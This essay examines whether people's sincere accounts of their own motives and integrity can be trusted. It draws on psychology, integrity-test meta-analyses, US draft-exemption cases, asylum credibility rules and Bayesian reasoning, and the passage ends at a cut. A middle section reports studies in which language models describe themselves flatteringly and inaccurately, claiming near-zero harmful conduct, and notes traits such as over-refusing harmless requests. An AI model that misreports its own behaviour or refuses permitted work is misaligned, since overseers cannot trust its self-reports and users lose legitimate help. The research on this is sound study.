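An interviewer who wanted to know why the manager kept quiet would do best to ask her soon afterwards, and to begin with what she noticed and intended, since people know these things best. The interviewer should not offer explanations until she has given her own. It might help to then mention a plausible cause that was certainly absent, such as a memo that never reached her. If she agrees that the memo influenced her, we should trust her other explanations less.

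### From trivial choices to long-held commitments

The most appealing defense of sincere people is that choosing stockings is nothing like keeping a commitment. People spend years thinking about their deepest commitments, discussing them with others and making sacrifices for them, so we might expect them to know more about why they act on those commitments than about why they thought of a detergent.

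Nisbett and Wilson expect people to be accurate about why they acted when their culture gives them clear rules and regular feedback on whether they follow those rules. University admissions officers, for example, should know reasonably well how much weight they give to different parts of an application. In the moral survey, Hall and colleagues found that people noticed more reversals of opinions they had expressed strongly. Among politically active people, those asked about current issues noticed more reversals than those asked about abstract principles, perhaps because they had argued about the issues before.

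But strong conviction only partly protected participants from missing the reversals. They missed 31.4% of them even when they had marked the end of the scale. Those who said their moral opinions were strong in general were no better than others at noticing reversals. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* also reports that young people were no better at noticing swaps when the choice was relevant to themselves.

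Important commitments also give people more to lose by admitting the truth. The shoppers had no reason to care whether position had influenced them, while Taylor's self-deceived scholar, Casaubon, had built his life around a flattering explanation of his own conduct. None of these experiments examined people explaining a commitment they had kept for years, so they don't show whether familiarity or self-interest usually has the greater effect.

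The reply is most convincing about what people are committed to. A manager who has argued for honesty throughout her career, and once risked her job for it, would probably notice if someone handed her a survey that recorded her as in favour of deceiving patients. But she could be right about her commitment and wrong about why she kept quiet on a particular occasion. She may value honesty, believe that provisional results mislead people, and also dread difficult conversations. Her sincerity is good evidence that the first two are real, but much weaker evidence that they, rather than the dread, explain her silence, because anyone in her position would find those two reasons the most plausible and comfortable.

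J probably did believe in duty, and he may have been right that it stopped him asking questions. But any of his colleagues would have given the same explanation, and J would probably have given it even if his real motive had been fear of his superiors. It would be more useful to ask him what he remembers of the day they told him to take no interest in the freight, and whether he ever saw a cargo list and looked away.

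## Whether self-descriptions predict conduct

People may accurately describe how they usually act even when they are wrong about why they acted. The hospital manager may not know why she kept quiet about one test result, but she was present for all her conversations with patients. If she says that she nearly always tells patients the truth, her staff could reasonably treat this as a prediction. The prediction would help them only if it were more accurate than guessing, and it would have to be more accurate than their own predictions to show that she knows herself better than they do.

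### Integrity tests in hiring

In the 1980s, written integrity tests became popular with American employers, and a federal law stopped most employers from screening applicants with lie detectors. "Overt" tests contain direct questions about dishonesty, such as how common the applicant thinks theft is and what they have stolen from past employers. Personality-based tests measure traits such as reliability and conscientiousness, and their purpose is disguised.

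Overt integrity tests rest partly on the assumption that people who steal think stealing is common and find excuses for it. An applicant who says that everyone takes things from work may therefore score badly without having said anything about himself. Employers use his answer as evidence of how he might behave, so the test could predict theft even if he doesn't realize he is likely to steal.

In *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests* (1992), Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt pooled 665 correlations between test scores and people's conduct or performance at work. They published a journal article, *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*, in 1993. They estimated that scores correlated at 0.47 with counterproductive behaviour, including theft, absenteeism, drug abuse and violence at work, and that applicants' scores correlated at 0.41 with supervisors' later ratings of their performance.

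Many of the studies behind the first figure, however, measured misconduct by asking people to admit to it. Ones and colleagues estimated a correlation of 0.58 with such admissions, but only 0.32 with outside evidence such as cash shortages and records of misconduct. The correlation with admissions is higher partly because people who admit to stealing on one form also admit to it on another. The 0.32 may be too low, because employers don't detect all misconduct.

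### The dispute over test publishers

Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012), in *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, repeated the analysis with stricter inclusion rules. Across 104 studies, integrity test scores correlated 0.32 with counterproductive behaviour and 0.15 with job performance. The correlation was 0.42 for self-reported misconduct but only 0.15 for misconduct in employee records.

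If half of all employees misbehaved and half scored badly on the test, a correlation of 0.42 would mean that about 71% of those with bad scores misbehaved, compared with 29% of the rest. With a correlation of 0.15, the figures would be about 58% and 42%.

Test publishers had supplied much of the earlier data. Ones and colleagues contacted publishers and test authors for all 43 tests listed in an earlier review, and some sent computer printouts that nobody had written up. Only 247 of the 665 correlations came from published research. Published and unpublished results hardly differed, but this is only partly reassuring, because published studies can also come from test publishers. Van Iddekinge and colleagues sorted the studies in their review by author and found a correlation with job performance of 0.27 in test publishers' studies and 0.12 in the others.

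Ones, Schmidt and Viswesvaran (2012), in *Integrity tests predict counterproductive work behaviors and job performance well*, replied that the new review used only part of the available data and included scales that were not integrity tests. They also argued that the gap between publishers' results and those of other researchers has several possible explanations and doesn't prove bias. Harris, Jones and colleagues (2012), in *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"*, pointed out that even the new review had found a meaningful link between the tests and misconduct. Van Iddekinge's team (2012), in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency*, answered that only about 30% of the earlier studies they could obtain met their standards.

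The gap could have an innocent explanation, such as publishers doing their research at companies that keep better records. But a company that sells a test also has little reason to release disappointing results, so the lower estimates are safer. The higher estimates may also be inflated by statistical corrections. In one group of studies, Ones and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.19 with supervisors' ratings, which rose to 0.32 after they corrected for factors such as the unreliability of the ratings. According to Hudson Solutions' *The value of assessment tools in personnel selection*, Paul Sackett and colleagues have since shown that the usual corrections often greatly exaggerate how well selection tests work.

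Even a weak correlation can be useful to a supermarket chain that hires thousands of people a year. It is much less useful for judging any one of them, and the hospital manager's score on such a test should hardly change what her staff think of her.

### Ratings by acquaintances

Another way to check people's self-descriptions is to ask those who know them. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, cites research by David Funder and Simine Vazire on how well people's self-ratings agree with other people's ratings of them. The two ratings agree best about traits that are easy to observe and not strongly good or bad.

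We should expect a person and their acquaintances to agree less about the person's integrity than about how much the person talks, because dishonest people try to hide what they do and nearly everyone wants to be honest.

When a manager's ratings of herself differ from her staff's ratings of her, the ratings alone can't show who is right. She may flatter herself, or her staff may have seen her only in meetings. The two sides can also agree and be wrong, as Casaubon and his neighbours are in *Middlemarch* when they think him a serious scholar. To find out who knows a person best, we have to compare both sets of ratings with what the person does on many occasions, and few researchers can follow someone around for long enough.

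### Questionnaires for language models

Comparing self-descriptions with conduct is much easier with language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from enormous amounts of writing. Companies train most of them further to act as helpful assistants. Researchers can put the same model in the same situation hundreds of times, each time in a new conversation, and count what it does. They can then compare the count with the model's description of itself without deciding whether the model is sincere or whether anyone stands behind its words, which Gaita denied.

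In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models standard personality questionnaires and then tasks adapted from psychology. In one task, the model answered a moral dilemma and then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion, to test whether it would change its answer. In another, it decided how many cards to turn over when some carried rewards and others penalties. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction that research on people would predict, which is about chance.

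Han and colleagues also instructed the models to be agreeable. The models then rated themselves as much more agreeable, but there was little consistent change in how often they gave in to users. Anyone who checked only the questionnaire would have thought the instruction had worked.

Still, these questionnaires describe human personality, so a model might know its own habits well and look inconsistent only because the questions fit people better than models. To test this, Contreras wrote 300 items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests and adding unwanted disclaimers. Twenty-five models answered every item 30 times. A panel of language models then rated 2,500 of the twenty-five models' replies to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated some of the same replies.

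The human raters and the panel agreed fairly well about how the models behaved, with an average correlation of 0.51. The models' descriptions of themselves correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09 on average. That correlation was highest for long-windedness, at 0.40. For caution, where the human raters and the panel agreed most closely, it was −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less cautious than the average model, but the human raters rated it as much more cautious.

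With only 25 models, the figures for single traits are very uncertain. The average is more trustworthy, and Contreras puts its upper limit at about 0.18. The models' answers were highly consistent across runs and across related items. Such consistency, normally a good sign in a questionnaire, was almost no evidence here of whether the answers were true. A person who has told the same story about herself for years may be consistent in the same way.

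The self-descriptions correlated more strongly with the panel's ratings (0.53) than with the human raters' (0.18) on one trait, responsiveness, which includes adapting to the user. The statistical evidence for this difference is weak. If it is real, the models may share an idea of good behaviour that makes them poor judges of one another, much as J's colleagues on the railway shared his idea of duty.

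Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, studied the advice that 25 models gave in everyday dilemmas. All the models rated themselves low on impulsiveness, but most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. That alone doesn't show that the self-ratings were wrong, because the researchers chose the dilemmas, and even a cautious adviser might favour the impulsive option in more than half of them. But the self-ratings also often failed to show which models were more impulsive than others, which the choice of dilemmas can't easily explain.

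### Stable habits that models describe badly

*AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence that the models had a settled character to describe, unlike Rameau's nephew. In the study, 18 models carried out 86 everyday tasks three times each, and the researchers recorded 23 habits, such as whether a model asked the user questions before answering and whether it stated its assumptions. They then built one profile of each model from half the tasks and another from the other half. Matching the profiles identified the right model about 90% of the time.

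Song and colleagues also asked 14 of the models to choose the option that best described their usual behaviour. On average, the models picked their most common behaviour for 50.9% of the habits, compared with 33.3% for random choices. GPT-5.6 Terra scored highest, at 69.6%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lowest, at 34.8%.

Such mismatches may arise partly because reading a question about a situation is very different from being in it. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) point out that a questionnaire typically states the important facts in a few sentences and offers a short list of answers. A model at work might have to find the same facts among office messages about lunch and a fire safety policy, without being told that it faces a moral choice. They accept that their evidence is preliminary, but J's case shows how this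 can happen to a person. If someone had asked him whether he would help to send people to their deaths, he could sincerely have said no, but at work he was looking at a timetable.

### Predicting oneself and predicting others

The models in Song and colleagues' study did better than chance, but they may have had no self-knowledge, since a model could beat random guessing by describing how a typical AI assistant behaves.

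*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) describes a way to distinguish a model's knowledge of itself from its knowledge of how such models generally behave. If the model knows itself, its answers about itself should predict its own conduct better than they predict other models' conduct, whereas if it has only the general knowledge, they should predict both about equally well.

The same reasoning applies to people. Suppose the manager says she gives bad news promptly on Mondays and tends to put it off on Fridays. If she does, and every other manager in the region also does this, she may just know what managers are like. But if she gets many details right that are true of her and false of the others, she must know something about herself. Nisbett and Bellows used similar logic when they compared readers' reports with outsiders' guesses.

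Blandfort and Pawar used nine sets of tests and nine models, three of which they ran both with and without extra reasoning. One set measured, for each academic subject, how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user disagreed with it. The model then estimated its own rate for each subject, and the researchers measured how closely its estimates correlated with the real rates. The table shows the average correlations across all the tests.

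| What the researchers used to predict a model's conduct | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Its answers about itself, given only a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its answers about itself, given its record in similar situations | 0.19 |
| A separate model's answers about it, given the same record | 0.28 |
| Its answers about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answers about AI agents in general, given the exact test questions | 0.28 |
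| Other models' answers about themselves, averaged, given the exact test questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured conduct, averaged | 0.53 |

More information made the predictions better, but asking about the model itself did not. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's conduct better than its own answers did. That comparison slightly favors the other models, because their answers were averaged, which reduces random error. Taken singly, each model's answers had a correlation of 0.27 with that model's conduct and 0.25 with other models' conduct.

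On some tests the models behaved nearly alike, so self-knowledge could add little. But they differed greatly on a test of whether they made different decisions about people from different demographic groups. Even on that test, when shown the exact questions, their answers about themselves predicted their behavior no better than their answers about AI agents in general, with a correlation of 0.26 for both.

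The models may have a little self-knowledge. After Blandfort and Pawar allowed for how the other models behaved, a model's predictions about itself still added a little information. They warn that this could also come from reading the test questions well. The larger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were not detectably better at predicting themselves, though the study can't rule out a small improvement.

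### "I would not"

The one clear effect of asking models about themselves was more flattering answers. For harmful conduct, models working only from a description estimated their own rates at about 15 percentage points below those of AI agents in general.

A follow-up experiment by Blandfort and Pawar suggests why. When they asked a model about itself, 72% of the estimates were exactly zero. When they changed only the subject of the question, to AI agents in general, the share of zeros fell to 49%. In the replies, a model asked what it would do tended to state a policy, such as "I would not", while the same model asked about other agents tried to estimate how often the behavior occurs.

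People can also respond with a decision when asked for a prediction. When Moran's gambler says "I won't", he is making a decision, but the friend he asks for a loan needs a prediction. Likewise, if a new doctor asks the manager, "Would you hide bad news from a patient?", the manager may answer "never" and mean it as a decision, while the doctor takes it as a prediction.

The doctor might learn more by asking how many managers out of a hundred would hide the news. Blandfort and Pawar tested this kind of question only on models, but integrity tests for people sometimes include similar questions about how common theft is.

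### Training a model on its own record

Since models don't seem to learn much about themselves in ordinary training, Blandfort and Pawar tried to teach them. They measured how strongly four models tended to answer "yes" whatever the question, then trained each model on its own results. All four became much better at predicting this tendency on kinds of questions they had not seen in training. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the correlation rose from −0.17 to about 0.7.

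But the training also changed how the models behaved. Llama-3.3-70B changed about five times as much as Gemma-4-31B, and after training it was partly describing its old behavior. The gains were also narrow. Another kind of training raised Llama's accuracy at predicting features of its next reply, such as the second word, from 45.8% to 73.6%, but hardly improved its descriptions of how it generally behaved. Similarly, the manager may know what she is about to say to a patient without knowing what she usually says to patients.

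Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish training a model's self-description to fit its behaviour from training its behaviour to fit its self-description. Either would remove the mismatch, but only the second resembles keeping a commitment. A car salesman who cheats his customers would describe himself more accurately if he stopped calling himself honest, but he would still be cheating them.

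A person who learns about her own record can change either her self-description or her conduct. Suppose the manager discovers that she has kept quiet on eight of ten difficult occasions. She could stop saying that honesty comes first, or she could start telling patients the truth. If she starts telling the truth, her staff should welcome the change, and her past record will soon be out of date.

### What carries over to people

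None of this shows that people know as little about themselves as the models do. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models get their self-descriptions from writing about AI assistants in general, and that their training doesn't reward them for tracking their own tendencies. People grow up among others who remember what they did and complain about it. The manager also remembers many of her conversations with patients, while the models in these studies had no record of their past behavior unless the researchers supplied one.

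We also can't treat the models' mistakes as sincere errors, because nobody has shown that the models mean what they say about themselves. The experiments show only that an agent can give a fluent, stable and mostly flattering description of itself that contains very little information specific to that agent. Those qualities are therefore weak evidence of self-knowledge in anyone.

Integrity tests agree much better with people's own admissions than with employers' records. Similarly, the models' answers agreed closely with their other answers but hardly at all with what people saw them do. So asking the manager again in different words won't help her staff much in finding out whether her description of herself is accurate.

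The question that most clearly carries over is where an agent's advantage comes from. Models predicted their own conduct better when they could read their records, but another model with the same records did at least as well. The manager's advantage over her staff may also come from having more of the record. She knows how she treated patients when nobody else was in the room, and her word may be the best evidence of those conversations apart from the patients' own. Her staff have much the same record as she does of the meetings they attended, and less reason to interpret it in her favor.

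## How courts and asylum officials judge sincerity from a person's own account

The hospital manager's staff can compare what she says with what they have seen her do, but draft boards and asylum officials often have to judge a stranger mostly from his own account. A mistake can send him to prison or back to people who want to kill him.

These officials ask a narrower question than whether someone has integrity. A draft board asks whether a man sincerely believes he must not fight, and an asylum official asks whether a woman's account of her persecution is credible. A sincere pacifist may cheat his business partners, and a refugee who tells the truth about her arrest may have betrayed her friends. J, the railwayman, would also have passed a test of sincerity.

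### Whether sincerity can be tried without truth

In the 1940s, American prosecutors charged members of the Ballard family with using the mail to defraud the followers of their "I Am" movement. The family said that the late Guy Ballard had been a divine messenger and that they could heal incurable diseases. The trial judge told the jurors to consider only whether the defendants honestly believed that Jesus had dictated some of the movement's teachings, not whether he really had. The jury convicted them. An appeals court ordered a new trial because it thought prosecutors should have had to prove that at least some of the claims were false.

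In *United States v. Ballard* (1944), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that the trial judge was right not to let the jury decide whether the Ballards' religion was true. It reasoned that otherwise a hostile jury could jail people for believing in the miracles of the New Testament. The majority sent the case back without deciding whether a jury could judge the Ballards' good faith.

Justice Robert Jackson, who thought the Ballards' teachings were humbug, would have dismissed the case. He did not see how a court could separate what people believe from what is believable. The best proof that someone knowingly lied about an event is usually that it never happened, and the trial judge had ruled out that proof. Jackson also thought that jurors with no religious experiences of their own would almost certainly disbelieve people who described theirs. Chief Justice Harlan Stone also dissented,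 but he would have let the convictions stand because he thought a state of mind was a fact that people could misrepresent like any other.

Jackson's first argument is strong when an account is about events. If the manager says she telephoned every patient and the hospital's records show no calls, her staff have good evidence that she is lying, because she would know whether she had made them. The argument is much weaker for moral convictions. A pacifist who says killing is always wrong isn't reporting something he could have seen to be false, so a draft board loses little by ignoring whether he is right and looking instead at how he has lived.

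### Disbelief needs some evidence

American draft law exempted ministers of religion and people whose religious training and belief made them conscientiously opposed to war in any form. A local board decided each claim, and an appeal board usually had the last word. Men who thought the boards were wrong could not appeal directly to a court. They typically refused to join the army and challenged the board's decision at the criminal trial that followed, where a judge could reject it only if it had "no basis in fact".

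Dickinson, a Jehovah's Witness, claimed to be a minister. When he registered in 1948, he was repairing radios for 40 hours a week. The next year he gave up that job, was baptized, and began spending 150 hours a month on religious work. He later presided over a congregation in California and lived on about $35 a month from occasional repairs. His draft board had an affidavit and letters from his church supporting this account and no evidence against it, but still classified him as available for service.

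In *Dickinson v. United States* (1953), the U.S. Supreme Court majority agreed that a man who wanted the exemption had to show clearly that he qualified. But once he had done so with uncontradicted evidence, the board could not reject his claim on suspicion alone. It could have questioned him under oath, called witnesses or asked federal investigators for help. Jackson, dissenting again, replied that a board has to be free simply to disbelieve someone. He thought Dickinson's youth and the timing of his ordination might reasonably have made the board suspicious.

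The majority's rule is fair, but it was easier to apply to Dickinson than it would be to most people whose integrity is in doubt. He had to prove how he spent his time, which other people could see, and the majority said his good faith was not at issue.

### The inconsistencies held against Witmer

Two years later, the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Witmer v. United States* (1955), in which the whole issue was the good faith of Philip Witmer, another Jehovah's Witness. Witmer worked 40 hours a week in a hat factory and grew some crops on his father's land. In January 1951, he asked his draft board to exempt him both as a farmer and as a conscientious objector. The board refused both requests in February. Eight days later, he said that he was a minister, and within another week he had left the factory.

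People who met Witmer tended to believe him. The FBI's report included statements that he seemed very religious and very sincere, and the hearing officer who interviewed him recommended exempting him as a conscientious objector. The Department of Justice recommended against the exemption, and the appeal board denied it. A court convicted him after he refused to join the army.

The justices found no sign in the record that Witmer had seemed shifty or evasive, so they looked at what he had said and done. They held four things against him:

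- He had asked for a farmer's exemption while knowing that, apart from a few acres for the family's own use, nobody had farmed the land for 23 years.
- He had written that the exemption for ministers did not apply to him, and claimed it as soon as the board rejected his other claims.
- He had promised that his farm would "contribute a satisfactory amount for the war effort", but later refused even noncombatant service, saying that a boy who makes snowballs is as responsible as the boy who throws them.
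- He had produced no evidence that he had ever expressed his objection to war before he needed an exemption.

The first two made him look willing to say anything to stay out of the army. "Even firemen become dubious after two false alarms," the majority wrote. They thought the third bore directly on his honesty about opposing war, and that the fourth might mean little by itself but added to the rest.

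Some of these points deserve less weight than others. A sincere pacifist who has just learned that he faces the draft has as much reason to try every exemption as a man who only wants to stay at home. The majority also admitted that Jehovah's Witnesses regard all their members as ministers, so a member's claim to be a minister would not normally suggest bad faith. And Witmer had stated his objection to war in his first set of papers, before anyone had refused him an exemption.

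Witmer's promise to help the war effort is harder to explain, because someone who thinks that making snowballs is as bad as throwing them should not offer to feed an army. Perhaps he had not noticed the conflict until someone asked him about noncombatant work. People often work out their principles under questioning, and Bernard Williams would say that this is partly how they come to have them. But each statement came when it might have won him an exemption, the promise as a farmer and the stricter principle as a conscientious objector, and a board could reasonably find that suspicious.

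His later refusal to join the army does not prove he was sincere. A man who just wanted a comfortable life would be unlikely to risk prison, but refusing was also how he could get a judge to review his case, so such a man might have refused if he expected to win.

The majority decided only that the board could have concluded from the file that Witmer was insincere, and that judges should not replace the board's view with their own.

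A lower court drew a similar conclusion in *Blalock v. United States* (1957). It said that a board could consider that a man had changed his attitude to defence work after learning that his earlier answer would hurt his case. Such a change is weaker evidence against someone if he can point to something other than his own advantage that changed his mind, as Taylor requires of people who revise their commitments.

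### The place of a belief in someone's life

Daniel Seeger's draft board did not doubt that he was sincere, but it denied him conscientious objector status because he would not say whether he believed in a Supreme Being, as the law then required. He described his religion as devotion to goodness and virtue for their own sakes.

In *United States v. Seeger* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in Seeger's favour, holding that a belief counted as religious if it was sincere and occupied the same place in a person's life as belief in God does for an orthodox believer. Draft boards had to give great weight to a man's own claim that his belief was religious, and could not reject the belief because they found it incomprehensible or false. They still had to decide, as a question of fact, whether it was "truly held".

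So the claimant has more authority over what his belief means to him than over whether he holds it. This is close to the modest view of first-person authority, which holds that people can usually tell us what they stand for but can't vouch for having lived by it. The question of what place a belief has in someone's life also resembles Lindemann's test of heft. The evidence the justices mentioned in Seeger's favour was largely about how he had lived. He had studied Quaker beliefs closely and spent his spare time working for a Quaker service organization.

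A companion case concerned a man called Jakobson, who believed in what he called "Godness". A hearing officer had found that he was insincere and that he had only a personal moral code, which did not qualify. The appeal board rejected his claim without saying which finding it had relied on, so the court of appeals ordered the charge against him dismissed. It is sensible to ask anyone who judges another person to state their grounds. If the manager's staff tell her that they no longer trust her, they should say whether they think she lied about her rule or just think the rule is bad, because she would need different evidence to answer each complaint.

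In 1971, the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed the boxer Muhammad Ali's conviction for refusing to serve in the military. To qualify for an exemption, he had to show that he opposed war in any form, that his opposition was based on religious training and belief, and that it was sincere. None of these requirements concerned whether he kept his promises or treated people well, so meeting them would have shown only that he was entitled to the exemption.

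### Asylum seekers without documents

Asylum officials mostly judge whether events happened, so unlike a draft board, they can't ignore whether an account is true. But people who flee their country seldom bring proof of what happened to them, and the officials they fled from won't supply it.

The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, recognizes this in its 1979 *Handbook* for officials, which says that refugees can hardly prove every part of their case, so officials often need to give them the benefit of the doubt. Officials should first obtain and check all the available evidence and be satisfied that the applicant is generally credible. The applicant's statements must be coherent and plausible, and must not conflict with generally known facts. The *Handbook* also says that untrue statements are not by themselves a reason to refuse someone refugee status.

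European Union law now sets similar conditions in Regulation 2024/1347, the Qualification Regulation. It is part of a package of asylum laws that began to apply on 12 June 2026, according to the EU's asylum agency, the EUAA (2026). Officials must accept a statement without further evidence if the applicant has made a genuine effort to support the claim, handed over whatever relevant material they have, and explained what is missing. The statement must also be coherent, plausible and compatible with what is known about the case and the country, and the applicant must be generally credible.

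The last condition makes these rules less generous than they sound. An official who can't decide whether to believe a woman's account of her arrest has to ask whether she is credible in general, and may have little to go on except the same account. The decision therefore depends heavily on what officials take as signs of credibility. *Untested assumptions* reports that a 2005 study of members of the Swedish Migration Board found that their most common rule of thumb was to look for contradictions between accounts a person gave on different occasions.

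### Refugees interviewed twice

This rule works only if truthful people tell the same story each time. *Discrepancies in autobiographical memories* (Herlihy, Scragg and Turner, 2002) tested this assumption with Kosovan and Bosnian refugees in England. Britain had admitted all of them through group programmes, so they had never had to describe their experiences to win asylum and had no obvious reason to lie.

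Jane Herlihy interviewed each refugee through an interpreter and asked them to recall one traumatic and one non-traumatic event. She asked 15 questions about the traumatic event, such as when it happened, and similar questions about the other. The refugees said whether each detail was central or peripheral to their experience. Between 3 and 32 weeks later, she asked the same questions again. Thirty-nine people completed both interviews.

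Every interviewee's account changed between the two interviews. On average, for every 100 details in the first interview, about 32 in the second were different or new. One man first said that military police had slapped his group around, and later said that the police had beaten them badly. Peripheral details changed more than central ones.

Among refugees with severe symptoms of post-traumatic stress, longer gaps between the interviews were associated with more discrepancies (a correlation of 0.70). The other refugees showed no such link. If officials treat discrepancies as signs of lying, they may be most likely to disbelieve traumatized people who have waited longest for a decision. This result is less secure than the main one, because the researchers had not predicted it and the group with severe symptoms had only 19 members. The Bosnians also waited more than five times as long between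 interviews as the Kosovans, so other differences between the two groups may have contributed.

The study included no one who was making up a story, so it shows that discrepancies are common in accounts that are probably honest, but not that they are just as common in false ones. Herlihy and her colleagues also counted new information as a discrepancy, though a person who remembers more the second time has not contradicted herself. Still, an official who rejects someone because two accounts differ in a few details is rejecting them for something every refugee in the study did.

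*Are Two Interviews Better Than One?* reports that the consistency of eyewitnesses' accounts is not strongly related to their accuracy. A lack of detail is also a poor sign of lying, because asylum seekers with post-traumatic stress and depression tend to have vaguer memories. *Refugee blues* finds that people who have suffered sexual violence report more difficulty disclosing personal information in official interviews. A woman who first mentions a rape at her appeal may seem to be embellishing her story when she has only now been able to talk about it.

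None of this would have helped Witmer much. Faulty memory can explain why a refugee gives two dates for the same arrest, but Witmer had not misremembered an event. He had made incompatible claims, a few months apart, about what he was willing to do, and each suited the exemption he was seeking at the time. For the same reason, the manager's staff shouldn't worry much if she forgets whether she spoke to a patient on Tuesday or Wednesday, but they should take more notice if she restates her rule whenever someone mentions a case that doesn't fit it.

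### Judging by manner

Officials who distrust the details of a story may rely instead on how the person tells it. In Witmer's case, the justices first looked for signs of shiftiness, but they did not treat his apparent sincerity as decisive.

In 2006, the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of experiments in which more than 24,000 people tried to tell lies from truths without special training or equipment. On average they were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They recognized 61% of the truthful statements but only 47% of the lies. An official of average ability who interviewed 100 liars and 100 honest people would therefore suspect 47 of the liars and 39 of the honest people. People whose jobs involve detecting lies did no better than others.

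Most of these experiments involved students and fairly unimportant lies. A person lying to stay out of prison may show more signs of lying, but an honest person facing prison is also likely to be nervous. The participants usually had nothing to check the statements against, whereas a real official can look at records and question witnesses. Officials therefore have reason to spend an interview collecting details that someone can check afterwards, and to pay less attention to whether the speaker looks away.

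In an earlier review, DePaulo and her colleagues found that many behaviours had little or no connection with lying, and that liars' stories contained fewer ordinary imperfections, such as corrections and admissions of forgetting. If that holds for asylum seekers, an official who rewards a smooth account may favour people who have rehearsed one.

A board that could detect lies perfectly would learn whether a man meant what he said about war, but it would still have to look at his life to learn what place the belief had in it.

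### Which mistake is worse

When the evidence remains unclear, the burden of proof determines who loses. In principle, both draft boards and asylum officials put that burden on the claimant, but they should tolerate different amounts of doubt because their mistakes have different consequences.

Suppose an official thinks that sending a real refugee home is nine times as bad as protecting someone who does not qualify. Faced with ten claims that each have a one-in-ten chance of being true, she would expect to do equal harm by refusing them all and by accepting them all. She should therefore accept any claim that is more likely than that. In general, if *p* is the probability that a claim is true, *A* the cost of wrongly accepting it and *R* the cost of wrongly refusing it, she should accept when:

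*p* > *A* / (*A* + *R*)

If refusing a genuine refugee and protecting someone who isn't one are equally bad mistakes, an official should grant protection when the person's story is more than 50% likely to be true. If refusing a genuine refugee is worse, the threshold is lower, and she can reasonably protect someone whose story she thinks is probably false. Officials don't calculate this way, and nobody can measure precisely how bad each mistake is, but this reasoning is why giving refugees the benefit of the doubt isn't gullible.

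In draft cases, the two kinds of mistake are closer in the harm they do. A pacifist who is wrongly refused must either serve against his conscience or go to prison, while if a board exempts a man who is pretending, someone else has to serve in his place. In his dissent in Dickinson's case, Jackson stressed that Congress wanted the duty to serve to be shared fairly, and that anyone who claims an exception normally has to prove it applies to him.

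American courts also protected the boards' decisions through the "no basis in fact" rule. A judge who thought a man was probably sincere still had to let the board's decision stand if there was some evidence against him. *United States v. Corliss* quotes an earlier court's description of this review as "the narrowest known to the law". The rule kept thousands of draft cases from becoming full trials, but it also makes Witmer's conviction weak evidence that he was lying.

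The same is true of less formal judgments. A patient who doubts the manager's explanation can ask another doctor about his test result, and he loses little by doing so even if she was telling the truth. The hospital would need much better evidence to dismiss her for dishonesty, since dismissal could end the career of someone who had followed a defensible rule. The patient and the hospital may agree about how likely she is to be honest, even if he seeks a second opinion and the hospital keeps her on.

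## How much a sincere account adds, and what further evidence is enough

The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought it was pointless to ask people whether they are honest, as a patient who doubts the hospital manager might do. He wrote that "if a man's honesty were called into question, it would be ridiculous" to rely on the man's own word. *Epistemic Circularity*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that the man would say he was honest whether he was or not.

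Reid was criticizing Descartes, who had tried to use reason to prove that reason is reliable. William Alston later called such arguments "epistemically circular", because they defend a source of belief with premises that come from that source. They may fail because they can't convince anyone who doubts the source. If the manager's staff doubt her word, they will also doubt her when she says she is trustworthy.

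The circular reasoning is harder to spot when someone makes many statements. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel imagined Roxanne, who has no way to check her car's fuel gauge. Each day she reads it, believes it, and counts the reading as correct. After ten days, she concludes that the gauge has a perfect record. The manager's staff would make the same mistake if they asked her every evening whether she had been honest that day and took her unbroken run of yeses as evidence that she had been.

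A person's word about themselves can be evidence. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, describes an island where knights always answer correctly and fools answer at random. A visitor meets a man who is equally likely to be either, and he tells her he is a knight. Every knight would say this, but only half the fools would, so the probability that he is a knight rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

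Now suppose that the island also has knaves, who always answer incorrectly, and that the man is equally likely to be a knight, a fool or a knave. A knave would also say that he was a knight. When the man says it, the probability that he is a knight rises from 33% to 40%, but so does the probability that he is a knave. The visitor can be more confident that he isn't a fool, but she has no more reason than before to believe the next thing he tells her.

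How much the manager's account counts as evidence likewise depends on what she would have said if some other explanation of her conduct were true.

### Bayes' rule

Barnett's results follow from Bayes' rule, which tells us how to revise the probability of an explanation when we get new evidence. If *H* is the explanation and *E* is the evidence, then:

P(*H* | *E*) = P(*E* | *H*) × P(*H*) / P(*E*)

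P(*H*) is the probability of the explanation before we have the evidence, and P(*H* | *E*) is its probability afterwards. P(*E* | *H*) is the probability of getting the evidence if the explanation is true. P(*E*) is the overall probability of getting the evidence, which we find by adding up P(*E* | *H*) × P(*H*) for every possible explanation.

To compare two explanations, we can use a simpler version:

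P(*H*₁ | *E*) / P(*H*₂ | *E*) = [P(*H*₁) / P(*H*₂)] × [P(*E* | *H*₁) / P(*E* | *H*₂)]

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If it is 3, the evidence triples the odds of *H*₁ relative to *H*₂. If it is 1, the evidence doesn't help us choose between them, however impressive it seems.

### An invented example

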